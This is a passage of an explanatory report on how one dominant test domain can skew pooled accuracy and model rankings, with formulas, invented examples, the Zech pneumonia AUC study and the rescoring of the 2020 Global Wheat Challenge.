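# When one large domain dominates a model's accuracy score

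## What does a single accuracy figure over several datasets measure?

Accuracy is the fraction of test examples on which a machine-learning model gives the right answer. Test sets often combine examples from several sources, such as different hospitals, countries or older datasets. Researchers commonly publish one accuracy figure for the whole collection, and readers rank models by it. If one source supplied most of the examples, the figure mostly measures accuracy on that source.

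A *domain* is a set of examples that share a source. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets for testing models on unfamiliar data, includes a dataset of small microscope images of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. The model has to decide whether an image contains tumour, and each hospital is a domain. Hospitals treat different patients, and they stain and photograph their slides differently, so a model trained on images from some hospitals may do worse on images from another. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *Domain generalisation* means performing well on domains that were absent from the training data. This dataset tests domain generalisation because no hospital appears in both the training set and the test set.

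### Four scores

Let there be $D$ domains, with $n_d$ test examples in domain $d$ and $N$ examples in total, and let $a_d$ be the model's accuracy on domain $d$. *Pooled accuracy* is the mean over all test examples, each counted once:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{n_d}{N}\, a_d$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$ is 1 when the prediction for example $i$ matches its label, and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is the same number written as an average of the per-domain accuracies, with each domain weighted by its *domain share*, $n_d/N$.

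*Domain-averaged accuracy* is the mean of the per-domain accuracies, each domain counted once whatever its size. *Worst-domain accuracy* is the accuracy on the domain where the model does worst:

$$A_{\text{domain}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} a_d, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \min_d a_d$$

*Class-averaged accuracy*, which many people call balanced accuracy, is an average over the possible answers, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", and ignores where the examples came from. With $C$ classes, and $r_c$ for the fraction of the examples of class $c$ that the model labels correctly (the *recall* of that class), it is

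$$A_{\text{class}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} r_c$$

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Four hospitals, A to D, contribute 1,000 test images in total, and two models have the following accuracies in per cent.

| | Test images | Domain share | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 800 | 80% | 92 | 88 |
| Domain B | 100 | 10% | 60 | 72 |
| Domain C | 60 | 6% | 55 | 70 |
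| Domain D | 40 | 4% | 50 | 68 |
| **Pooled accuracy** | | | **84.9** | 84.5 |
| **Domain-averaged accuracy** | | | 64.3 | **74.5** |
| **Worst-domain accuracy** | | | 50 | **68** |

In domain A, model X gets 736 images right and model Y gets 704, so X leads by 32. On the other 200 images, X gets 113 right and Y gets about 141, which cuts X's overall lead to about four images out of 1,000. X therefore has the higher pooled accuracy, even though it is 12 to 18 points less accurate than Y at three of the four hospitals.

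All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. Pooled accuracy is the probability that the model is right about an image drawn at random from all the images. Domain-averaged accuracy is the probability that it is right about an image drawn at random from a randomly chosen hospital, with each hospital equally likely. This equals the pooled accuracy the model would have if all four hospitals sent the same number of images. So 84.9 is a fair forecast for X as long as the images keep arriving in the proportions 80, 10, 6 and 4, and 64.3 is a fair forecast if they arrive in equal numbers. It is a mistake to assume that a figure for one mix also applies to another mix or to every hospital.

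Worst-domain accuracy does not predict accuracy on any fixed mix of domains, because the worst domain can differ between models. It can, however, reveal differences between models with similar averages. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake-news detectors on Weibo21, a set of Chinese social-media posts sorted by topic. Two of the detectors have nearly the same average accuracy, at 91.58 and 91.63 per cent, but score 86.96 and 89.66 per cent on their weakest topics. A third averages 88.65 per cent, but scores 97.37 per cent on military news and 75.00 per cent on science.

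Class-averaged accuracy gives equal weight to each class, not to each dataset, so it corrects for rare answers but not for small datasets. *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge* (Schuller, Steidl and Batliner, 2009) set a task of sorting children's speech into five emotional categories, one of which was far more common than the rest. A program that always guesses the common category has an accuracy of 65.1 per cent on this task, but a class-averaged accuracy of 20 per cent, the level of chance. The gap is smaller when the errors are less extreme. In a three-class example in *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a model labels 80 of 100 cases correctly but finds only half the members of one class, and its class-averaged accuracy is 74.4 per cent.

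Suppose that half of the 1,000 hospital images show tumour and half do not. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes, equals ordinary accuracy when the classes are of equal size, according to the guide to the *Metrics and scoring* functions in scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning. Models X and Y would then have balanced accuracies of 84.9 and 84.5. X would still come first, because one domain can dominate a benchmark even when its classes are perfectly balanced.

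Before computing a domain-averaged score, someone has to decide where one domain stops and the next begins. In the first edition of a large collection of wheat photographs, a domain held all the images from one location and one sensor. *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* (David, Serouart and colleagues, 2021) narrowed it to a single session in the same experimental plot, because wheat looks different as it ripens. One Australian domain of 142 images became six domains of 14 to 30 images each. Regrouping the same predictions in this way doesn't affect pooled accuracy, but it can change domain-averaged accuracy. If hospital A turned out to use two scanners, and an analyst split its 800 images into two domains of 400 with the same accuracy in each, X's domain-averaged accuracy would rise from 64.3 to 69.8 and Y's from 74.5 to 77.2.

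### "Weighted" and "unweighted"

The literature has no settled names for these scores. "Weighted accuracy" and "unweighted accuracy" have opposite meanings in different fields, and sometimes within the same field.

In *Global Wheat Challenge 2020*, David, Ogidi and colleagues (2021) analyse a competition to find wheat heads in field photographs. They use "Weighted Accuracy" to mean domain-averaged accuracy, which they calculate by averaging the image scores within each domain and then averaging the results over the domains. (The accuracy of a single image is itself a fraction, since a photograph can contain dozens of wheat heads.) The name makes sense for the images, because each has weight $1/(D\,n_d)$ and so counts for more if it comes from a small domain. In the hospital example, an image from D would count twenty times as much as an image from A. The domains themselves all have the same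 weight, but the 2021 dataset paper, which keeps the formula, renames it "weighted domain accuracy" and describes it as a weighted average of the domain accuracies.

In scikit-learn, "weighted" means nearly the reverse. The option of that name multiplies each class's score by the frequency of the class in the test data, so large classes count for more. Applied to recall, it takes the reader straight back to pooled accuracy. If $n_c$ is the number of examples in class $c$, then the model labels $n_c r_c$ of them correctly, and

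$$\sum_{c} \frac{n_c}{N}\, r_c = \frac{\text{all correct answers}}{N} = A_{\text{pooled}}$$

Many results tables follow this usage. *DecAlign* (2025), a paper on models that combine several kinds of input, such as text and sound, reports a "weighted average accuracy" that weights each emotion class in proportion to its number of utterances. A column headed "weighted accuracy" may therefore contain either the domain-averaged score or the score that domain averaging is meant to replace.

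The term "unweighted accuracy" is also easy to misread. Researchers who work on emotion in speech generally use it to mean the average of the accuracies for each class, whereas most outsiders would take it to mean that each example counts equally. The usage goes back at least to a 2009 challenge, in which Schuller and colleagues ranked entries by "unweighted average" recall and called plain accuracy "weighted average" recall. They ranked by the unweighted average because the classes were unbalanced, and *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) makes the same choice for the same reason. The terms are still in use in *Emotion as a Distribution* (Lin, Yang and Chen, 2026), which reports 73.0 per cent unweighted and 71.4 per cent weighted accuracy for the same system. *MERaLiON-SER* (2025), also on speech emotion, explicitly equates unweighted average recall with balanced accuracy.

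Not every paper in the field follows this convention. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026), a thesis, defines unweighted accuracy as total correct predictions over total samples. It then defines weighted accuracy by the formula above, which reduces to the same thing, so its two metrics are always equal. *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026) gives four figures for a model that classifies 36 of 65 recordings correctly: an "unweighted" accuracy of 55.4 per cent, two "weighted" accuracies of 90.6 and 24.2 per cent, and a per-class average of 85.1 per cent. The per-class average can be reproduced by assuming six classes and scoring each as a separate yes-or-no question. Each of the 29 errors then produces a wrong answer for two classes and a right answer for the other four, which makes 58 wrong answers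 out of 390. A reader who saw only the 90.6 per cent would not know that the model misclassifies almost half the recordings.

"Micro" and "macro" are better terms, provided the author says what the groups are. A micro average pools all the examples, and a macro average gives each group the same weight. In scikit-learn, the groups are classes. In *Gate AI* (2026), a security evaluation for language models, the groups are source datasets, so the macro score is an average over domains. In the *Groups & Benchmarks* guide for lm-evaluation-harness, a tool for testing language models, the groups are a benchmark's subtasks. The tool pools by default, so a subject with 200 questions has four times the weight of one with 50.

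The rest of this report uses the four names defined above: pooled, domain-averaged, class-averaged and worst-domain accuracy. The terms "weighted" and "unweighted" accuracy appear only when referring to other people's labels.

### Small domains and unseen domains

Model X does badly on domains B, C and D, but the table doesn't show why. The model may have been trained on images from all four hospitals, with only a handful from the smaller three, or on images from hospital A alone. Both cases could produce the same accuracies, but they call for different remedies and support different predictions about accuracy at a fifth hospital.

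Koh and colleagues formalise the distinction between *subpopulation shift* and *domain generalisation* by treating the training and test data as mixtures of domains. Domain $d$ has the share $q_d^{\text{train}}$ in the training data and $q_d^{\text{test}}$ in the test data. Under subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in the training data and only the shares differ. The usual aim is to minimise the error on the worst domain. Under domain generalisation, the training and test domains don't overlap, and the usual aim is a low average error on the test data. Researchers have developed quite different training methods for the two problems.

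One of the WILDS tasks illustrates weakness on a domain that the model has seen too little of. The model must classify land use into 62 categories from satellite images. The training data covers all five world regions, but has far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Accuracy is 55.3 per cent for the Americas and 32.8 per cent for Africa. The test images are also several years newer than the training images, so Koh and colleagues class the task as a hybrid of the two problems. A pooled accuracy figure hides the weakness on Africa, but breaking the results down by region reveals it, because the test set includes African images.

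Test results can fail to show a model's weakness on unseen domains. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers trained on many public datasets to flag malicious prompts to language models. It measures their performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One simple classifier, which uses the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.997 on new examples from its training datasets. Its AUC fell to 0.912 under *leave-one-dataset-out evaluation*, which involves training on all datasets but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. The first test measures *in-distribution* performance, on new examples from the training domains, and the second measures *out-of-distribution* performance, on examples from other domains. Reweighting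 the first test could not have revealed the drop, because a domain with no test examples has zero weight in the pooled score and is also missing from the domain average.

In practice, the two failures are not always distinct, because a test domain may occur in the training data but only very rarely, as Koh and colleagues note. Pretraining makes them harder to tell apart. Many image classifiers now start from a model such as CLIP, already trained on at least 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and are then trained on the domains that the benchmark lists. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, found evidence that the supposedly unseen test domains of common benchmarks were already present in such pretraining data. For these models, a good score on an "unseen" domain may partly reflect earlier exposure to it.

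## When does the largest domain decide which model ranks first?

Write $w_d$ for the domain share $n_d/N$ and $\bar{a}$ for the domain-averaged accuracy. The gap between pooled and domain-averaged accuracy is

$$A_{\text{pooled}} - A_{\text{domain}} = \sum_{d}\left(w_d - \tfrac{1}{D}\right)a_d = \sum_{d}\left(w_d - \tfrac{1}{D}\right)(a_d - \bar{a}) = D\,\operatorname{cov}(w, a)$$

The middle step works because the terms $w_d - 1/D$ sum to zero, so subtracting the same number from every accuracy doesn't change the weighted sum. The covariance is the mean, over domains, of the product of the two deviations. It is positive when the model tends to do better on larger domains. The gap is 20.7 points for hospital model X and 10.0 points for hospital model Y.

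Economists have used this identity since the 1990s. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, credit it to Olley and Pakes (1996), who split an industry's productivity into the plain mean over its firms and a covariance between productivity and market share. Their covariance is a sum over firms, not divided by the number of firms, so the factor $D$ disappears. A positive covariance in an industry means that the more productive firms have the larger market shares, but in a test set it may only mean that the hospital with the most images also has the easiest ones.

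The two scores agree if all domains have the same size, as *Model validation in machine learning* points out. The identity implies that they also agree when domains differ greatly in size, as long as size and accuracy are uncorrelated.

For a ranking, the accuracies themselves matter less than the differences between models. Let $\delta_d$ be model X's lead over model Y on domain $d$, negative where X is behind. The same algebra gives

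$$\sum_d w_d\,\delta_d \;-\; \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \delta_d = D\,\operatorname{cov}(w, \delta)$$

X therefore wins on pooled accuracy and loses on domain-averaged accuracy exactly when its pooled lead is positive but smaller than $D\,\operatorname{cov}(w,\delta)$. In the hospital example, the lead is 0.38 points and the covariance term is 10.63. The order changes because A is the only hospital where X beats Y. Both models also do best at A, but that alone would not change their order.

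### How much can a model lose on the small domains?

Suppose that a model gains $g$ points over its rival on the largest domain, which has share $w$, and loses $\ell$ points on each of the others. It has the higher pooled accuracy if $wg > (1-w)\ell$, and the higher domain-averaged accuracy if $g > (D-1)\ell$. In terms of the loss per point gained, the two conditions are

$$\frac{\ell}{g} < \frac{w}{1-w} \quad\text{(pooled)}, \qquad \frac{\ell}{g} < \frac{1}{D-1} \quad\text{(domain-averaged)}$$

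With four domains, the limits are as follows.

| Share of the largest domain | Largest loss per point gained, pooled | Largest loss per point gained, domain-averaged | Losses for which the two scores disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | **0.33 to 1** |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.33 | **0.33 to 4** |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.33 | **0.33 to 9** |

At a share of 0.9, a model that gains one point on the largest domain and loses eight on each of the other three still ranks higher on pooled accuracy. The range of disagreement disappears only when $w = 1/D$, meaning that all domains are the same size. Adding more small domains without changing $w$ doesn't affect the pooled limit, but it lowers the domain-averaged limit, which is 1/19 of a point with 20 domains.

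Real losses are rarely the same on every domain, but the conditions still hold if $\ell$ is the mean loss on the other domains, weighted by share for the pooled score and unweighted for the domain average. X beats Y by 4 points at hospital A and trails it by a share-weighted mean of 14.1 points elsewhere, so it loses 3.5 points per point gained, not far below the pooled score's limit of 4. The unweighted mean loss is 3.75 points per point gained, about eleven times the limit for the domain average.

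If two models never differ by more than $r$ points on any other domain, a lead of more than $r(1-w)/w$ points on the largest domain guarantees the higher pooled accuracy. For $r = 18$, the required lead is 18 points when the largest domain's share $w$ is 0.5, 4.5 points when it is 0.8 and 2 points when it is 0.9. But a domain can't decide a ranking if all the models score the same on it. If X and Y both had 92 per cent at hospital A, the 200 images from the other hospitals would determine the order, and Y would rank first on both scores. A dominant domain on which every model scores close to 100 per cent may therefore distort the ranking very little, although it still raises every model's pooled accuracy.

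### The effective number of domains

A single number can express how concentrated a test set is. The *effective number of domains* is

$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_d w_d^2}$$

It equals $D$ when all the shares are equal and approaches 1 as one domain's share approaches 1. For the four hospitals it is $1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.0036 + 0.0016) \approx 1.5$, so the pooled score is about as concentrated as a score over one and a half equal hospitals. Ecologists use the same formula to count the species in a community, and political scientists use it to count the parties in a parliament.

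The effective number also limits how far the two scores can diverge. Writing the covariance as a correlation times two standard deviations gives

$$D\,\operatorname{cov}(w,\delta) = \rho\,\sigma_\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{D}{D_{\text{eff}}} - 1}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between share and lead, and $\sigma_\delta$ is the standard deviation of the lead across domains. The square root is 1.27 for the four hospitals. For a largest share of 0.5 and three equal small domains, $D_{\text{eff}}$ is 3 and the square root is only 0.58.

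$D_{\text{eff}}$ requires only the example counts, so it can serve as a warning before anyone runs a model. However, it doesn't measure $\rho$ or $\sigma_\delta$ and can't show that a ranking is wrong. Like the domain average, it also depends on how the domains are defined. Splitting hospital A by scanner would raise $D_{\text{eff}}$ from 1.5 to 3.0.

### Why this is not Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The case of X and Y looks similar but is not an example of the paradox, because X wins at hospital A, which has a weight of 80 per cent in the pooled score.

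When all models answer the same test examples, a model that wins in every domain also wins on pooled accuracy and on the domain average, so a true Simpson reversal of pooled accuracy is impossible. The shares $w_d$ are the same for every model, so if every $\delta_d$ is positive, $\sum_d w_d \delta_d$ is positive too.

A model that is more accurate in every domain can still score lower overall if the models are tested on different mixes of domains. For example, a model Z that is two points worse than X at every hospital scores 82.9 per cent on the original 1,000 images. If another team tests X on equal numbers of images from each hospital, X scores 64.3 per cent, and Z looks almost 19 points better. This can happen when someone compares figures from separate papers, or when models can decline questions and are scored only on the ones they answer.

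### AUC and F1 are not share-weighted averages

The guarantee belongs to accuracy and to other scores that are means over single examples. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, show that two common measures of predicted probabilities, the Brier score and log loss, are also share-weighted averages of their values in each group. AUC isn't. It compares random positive cases with random negative ones, so it is a mean over pairs, and in a pooled test set the two members of a pair can come from different domains. With $P_i$ positive cases in domain $i$, $Q_j$ negative cases in domain $j$, and $P$ and $Q$ for the totals,

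$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \frac{P_i\,Q_j}{P\,Q}\,\text{AUC}_{ij}$$

Here $\text{AUC}_{ij}$ is the chance that a positive example from domain $i$ outscores a negative one from domain $j$. Only the terms with $i = j$ are per-domain AUCs. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gave the two-group version of this decomposition and cited Kallus and Zhou (2019) for the cross-group term, although Sudjianto and Liu later presented the decomposition as the first formal one of its kind.

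In a six-example illustration by Sudjianto and Liu, the model ranks one group perfectly (AUC 1.0) and the other no better than chance (0.5), yet the pooled AUC is 0.889. Five of the nine positive-negative pairs contain one example from each group, and the model ranks all five correctly.

If every domain has the same proportion of positives, within-domain pairs make up $\sum_d w_d^2$ of the total, which is $1/D_{\text{eff}}$. That is about 66 per cent for the four hospitals and would be 25 per cent if they were equal in size. Because the remaining pairs are cross-domain, a model can have the higher AUC in every domain and the lower pooled AUC on the same examples. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that ranks perfectly within each group but places every example of one group above every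 example of the next. If half the examples in each group are positive, this score orders all the within-group pairs and half of the others correctly, so its pooled AUC is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_d w_d^2$. On four equal hospitals that would be 0.625, lower than the pooled AUC of a rival with an AUC of 0.7 at every hospital and scores comparable between hospitals. On the 80/10/6/4 mix it would be 0.83, higher than the rival's.

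Movahhedrad and colleagues also looked for such reversals in real data. They took 11,019 saved answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four tasks, and compared 35 methods for estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong. In the half of the data kept for confirmation, one method beat another on all four tasks in 239 pairs, and in 66 of those pairs the order reversed under some mix of the tasks. All 66 reversals vanished when the researchers put each method's scores on a common scale across tasks. Of the 62 reversals they had found in the other half of the data, only 13 held up in the confirmation half under all three ways of marking answers right or wrong. The researchers also compared four confidence scores for an image classifier on corrupted photographs, in pairs and at three levels of severity. In 15 of these 18 comparisons, one score won on each of four families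 of corruption, and on held-out images it also won under every mix of those families. Such reversals can therefore occur but are far from universal, and they depend heavily on whether the scores are comparable across domains.

A smaller discrepancy appears in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026), which compares methods for classifying slides of stomach tissue from five hospitals. Two of the methods, CHIME-MIL and ACMIL, don't differ significantly in AUC averaged over the hospitals, but ACMIL's pooled AUC is 0.009 higher. The study holds out one hospital at a time, so a separately trained model scores each hospital's slides. Pooled AUC therefore also tends to be higher for a method whose five models happen to use similar scales.

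F1 combines precision and recall into $2\,TP / (\text{actual positives} + \text{predicted positives})$, where $TP$ is the number of positives the model finds. Pooling adds up the numerators and denominators across domains, which weights each domain's F1 by its actual plus predicted positives instead of its share of the examples. The predicted positives depend on the model, so two models tested on the same examples can have different weights, which makes Simpson's paradox possible again. In this invented example, each domain has 50 positive and 150 negative cases.

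| | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| Domain 1: predicted positives (correct) | 50 (45) | 50 (44) |
| Domain 1: F1 | **90.0** | 88.0 |
| Domain 2: predicted positives (correct) | 100 (30) | 10 (10) |
| Domain 2: F1 | **40.0** | 33.3 |
| Pooled F1 | 60.0 | **67.5** |

S has a higher F1 than T in both domains. But S predicts many more positives than T in domain 2, where both models do badly, so domain 2 has 60 per cent of the weight in S's pooled F1 and under 38 per cent in T's.

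### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Within one population, AUC is unaffected by how common a condition is. In an example in *Model validation in machine learning*, adding negatives until positives fall from 50 to 5 per cent of the cases leaves AUC at 0.934, while average precision drops from 0.918 to 0.463. But how common the condition is does affect AUC when the test set pools domains where it is common with domains where it is rare.

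*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is the classic demonstration. It used 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. The researchers trained a then-standard image classifier on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, then tested it on new patients from both hospitals and on the Indiana images.

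| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH, pooled, ranking images by hospital alone | 0.861 |

The pooled AUC is higher than the AUC at either hospital, so it can't be an average of the two. Most of the increase comes from ranking patients by hospital. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient reaches an AUC of 0.861 (last row).

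The NIH supplied 72 per cent of the pooled test images, but so few of them showed pneumonia that only about 7 per cent of the pairs lie within the NIH. Roughly 73 per cent of the pairs compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who does not. Given the two per-hospital AUCs, the classifier must have ranked about 98 per cent of all cross-hospital pairs correctly. The pooled AUC of 0.931 therefore mostly measures how well the classifier separates patients with pneumonia at one hospital from patients without it at the other, and it could do much of that by recognising the hospital.

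Zech and colleagues trained a second classifier to recognise the hospital, and it identified the source of more than 99.9 per cent of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Some of the clues were metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, the team drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 on Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9 per cent and the NIH 0.1 per cent, the pooled AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Swapping the two rates gave 0.849 and 0.683. Because the researchers set the rates themselves, this is strong evidence that the difference in rates caused the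 effect. The Indiana figures are less precise because only 39 patients in that test set had pneumonia. Part of the original difference in rates may also come from labelling, as the program that labelled Mount Sinai's reports counted mentions of possible pneumonia as positive.

The study also contains a result that seems to break the averaging rule for accuracy, which holds only if the predictions stay the same. The same classifier had an accuracy of 24.3 per cent on the NIH images, 63.0 per cent on Mount Sinai's and 73.2 per cent on the two together, although the share-weighted mean is about 35 per cent. The predictions changed because the researchers chose a new decision threshold for each test set, so that the classifier identified 95 per cent of the pneumonia cases in that set. About nine in ten of the pooled cases were from Mount Sinai, so the classifier could miss many of the NIH cases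 and still meet the target.

If one radiologist read images from both hospitals in a single queue, it would make sense to put Mount Sinai's first, and the pooled AUC of 0.931 would describe how well the classifier sorted that queue. But when people use the ranking only within each group, Movahhedrad and colleagues consider the average of the per-group AUCs the appropriate score. A hospital that sorts its own patients uses the ranking this way, so the relevant figure for Mount Sinai is 0.805.

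Later work on chest images found similar failures at new hospitals. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, classifiers lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospital systems, and those trained on data from a single region also did poorly elsewhere. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AUC falls less than F1 or the area under the precision–recall curve when models are tested on another dataset, so a study that reports only AUC may understate the loss.

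The closest recent test of the Zech effect concerns speech. In *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection*, Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026) combined five collections of recordings from 590 speakers in three languages. Depression rates ranged from 11 to 52 per cent across the collections. The paper gives a formula for the AUC of a rule that scores speakers only by their collection. The formula needs only the counts of positives and negatives in each collection, and here it gives 0.697. Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling then trained simple classifiers on six numerical representations of the speech. On new speakers from the same five collections, the classifiers had pooled AUCs of 0.629 to 0.725, and five of the six fell below 0.697. On collections left out of the training data, all six scored between 0.434 and 0.475, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

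Two further experiments give different estimates of how much of that drop is due to the unequal rates. Polak and colleagues first shuffled the depression labels within each collection, which removes any real link between voice and depression but keeps the rates the same. The pooled score still exceeded the held-out score by 0.060 on average over four of the representations. They then removed speakers until every collection had the same rate, and the gap shrank by 0.145 for one representation and 0.183 for another. Removing a similar number of speakers without changing the rates made almost no difference. Both experiments suggest that the unequal rates are a cause, but the size of the effect remains uncertain because there were only five collections and the confidence intervals after equalisation were wide.

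## What happened when the Global Wheat Challenge was rescored?

The best-documented case of a dominant domain is the Global Wheat Challenge, a 2020 competition to find wheat heads (the ears that hold the grain) in field photographs. About 78 per cent of its test images came from one Japanese source. The organisers later rescored a sample of the entries, giving each domain equal weight, and in 2021 they ran a second competition under different rules.

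Breeders count the wheat heads per square metre in a plot because this number is one of the main components of yield. They still count by hand, with errors of around 10 per cent. Software can count heads in photographs, but a program trained on one field often does badly on another where the variety, ripeness, light or camera differs. The competition was meant to find programs without this weakness. Ian Stavness, a computer scientist and co-organiser, said in the University of Saskatchewan's *USask and GIFS host global software competition to advance digital agriculture* that the software should work as well for a farmer in Australia as in the university's own fields.

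### The 2020 competition

*Global Wheat Head Detection (GWHD) Dataset* (David, Madec and colleagues, 2020) describes 2,219 photographs from 11 sources, supplied by nine institutions in seven countries. The team cut them into 4,698 square images and drew a rectangular box around each of 188,445 wheat heads. All 3,422 images from Europe and North America went into the training set, and all 1,276 from Australia, Japan and China went into the test set. The organisers chose this over the more usual random split so that the competition would test domain generalisation, which here meant performance on varieties, environments and cameras absent from the training set.

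Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, hosted the challenge from May to August 2020. It offered 15,000 dollars in prizes and attracted 2,245 competitors.

Each entry had to draw a box around every wheat head. To decide whether a drawn box matched a labelled one, the scoring program divided the area that the two boxes shared by the total area that they covered together. This ratio is called *intersection over union*, and a match requires it to exceed some threshold $t$. Every match is a true positive (TP), every drawn box without a match is a false positive (FP), and every labelled head without a match is a false negative (FN). According to David, Ogidi and colleagues (2023), in *Global Wheat Head Detection Challenges*, the accuracy on image $i$ was an average over six thresholds:

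$$A_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t}\frac{TP_i(t)}{TP_i(t)+FP_i(t)+FN_i(t)}, \qquad t = 0.50,\ 0.55,\ \dots,\ 0.75$$

Suppose an image shows 40 heads and a detector draws 38 boxes. If 30 boxes match at the loosest threshold, there are 8 false positives and 10 false negatives, so the accuracy is 30/48, or 0.625. If only 24 match at the strictest threshold, the accuracy is 24/54, or 0.444. A box that narrowly misses the threshold counts against the detector twice, as a false positive and as a false negative.

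At the strict thresholds, small differences in where people draw the edges of a head can prevent a match. For a square box 77 pixels wide, about the typical size in the dataset, a sideways shift of about 26 pixels prevents a match at a threshold of 0.5, while about 11 pixels is enough at 0.75.

The final score was the mean of $A_i$ over all the test images. This is pooled accuracy with an image as the example.

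### How much of the score came from one source?

The 2020 dataset paper lists the image counts for each source. They give the following shares of the pooled score.

| Test source | Place | Images | Share of the pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| utokyo_1 | Tsukuba, Japan | 994 | **77.9%** |
| UQ_1 | Gatton, Australia | 142 | 11.1% |
| utokyo_2 | Hokkaido, Japan | 120 | 9.4% |
| NAU_1 | Baima, China | 20 | 1.6% |

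The effective number of domains is about 1.6, nearly the same as for the four invented hospitals. If each source had equal weight, an image from Baima would count about fifty times as much as one from Tsukuba. By the condition derived earlier for pooled accuracy, a detector could lose up to 3.5 points on average on the other three sources for each point it gained on utokyo_1 and still raise its pooled score.

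These counts cover the whole test set, but Kaggle based the final ranking only on the private part. Competitors could see their scores on the rest, the public test set, during the competition. The organisers drew both parts at random from the same four sources, so utokyo_1's share of the private test set must have been close to 78 per cent. If the private test set held half of the images, for example, that share would usually be within about two points of 78 per cent, and only about ten images would come from Baima.

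Because the draw was random, the public leaderboard was weighted towards Tsukuba, just as the final ranking was. Competitors who adjusted their settings to raise their public score were mostly adjusting them to Tsukuba. The prize-winning entries also used *pseudo-labelling*, which meant running a trained model on the unlabelled public images and then training it further on its own predictions. Most of this extra training data would also have come from Tsukuba.

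### The new ranking

David and colleagues rescored entries in the 2020 competition by domain-averaged accuracy, which changed the order of the leading entries as follows. The names and pooled scores come from the 2023 account.

| Entry | Pooled score | Place in the competition | Place with equal weight per domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DungNB | 0.690 | 1 | 3 |
| OverFeat | 0.688 | 2 | **1** |
| Javu | 0.684 | 3 | below 100 |
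| Ninth-placed entry | | 9 | 2 |

Only 0.002 separated DungNB from OverFeat, so a small change in the weights could easily have swapped them. For instance, an entry that led by 0.004 on utokyo_1, trailed by 0.07 on the Baima images and tied elsewhere would win by 0.002 on the pooled score but lose by about 0.017 on the average of the four sources. Javu's fall is more surprising, because it was only 0.006 behind the winner on the pooled score and dropped behind a hundred other entries.

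Besides changing the weights, the organisers used corrected labels and wrote their own scoring program, because Kaggle's was not public. In a supplement to his doctoral thesis, *The challenge of robust trait estimates with Deep Learning*, David (2021) reports that the new program gave similar but not identical scores, and warns that such small differences can change the ranking severely. The published comparison is between the official Kaggle ranking and the new one, so it mixes the effect of the weights with the effects of the labels and the program.

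The label corrections may have been large enough to affect the ranking, since the top three entries scored less than 0.01 apart. When the organisers relabelled the images for the 2021 edition of the dataset, the number of boxes fell by 7 per cent in utokyo_1 (from 29,174 to 27,195), 3 per cent in the Australian source and 1 per cent in the Chinese source. If the rescoring used similar corrections, they changed utokyo_1, the dominant source, the most.

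The organisers also rescored only a sample of the entries. Adding the rest could lower an entry's place in the new ranking but could not raise it. Javu therefore fell at least as far as this ranking shows, and OverFeat may not have been the best of all 2,245 entries under equal weights.

The rescoring shows that the leaders' order depended on how the organisers scored them, but not how much of the change in order came from the weights.

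### A reversal within one experiment

A table in the same analysis gives cleaner evidence. David and colleagues ran an *ablation study*, in which researchers train a model several times, adding or removing one component at a time. The components included forms of *data augmentation*, which alters the training images to make them more varied, such as Mixup, which blends two images into one. The table gives both scores for each version, so different competitors or different labels can't explain a disagreement between the scores.

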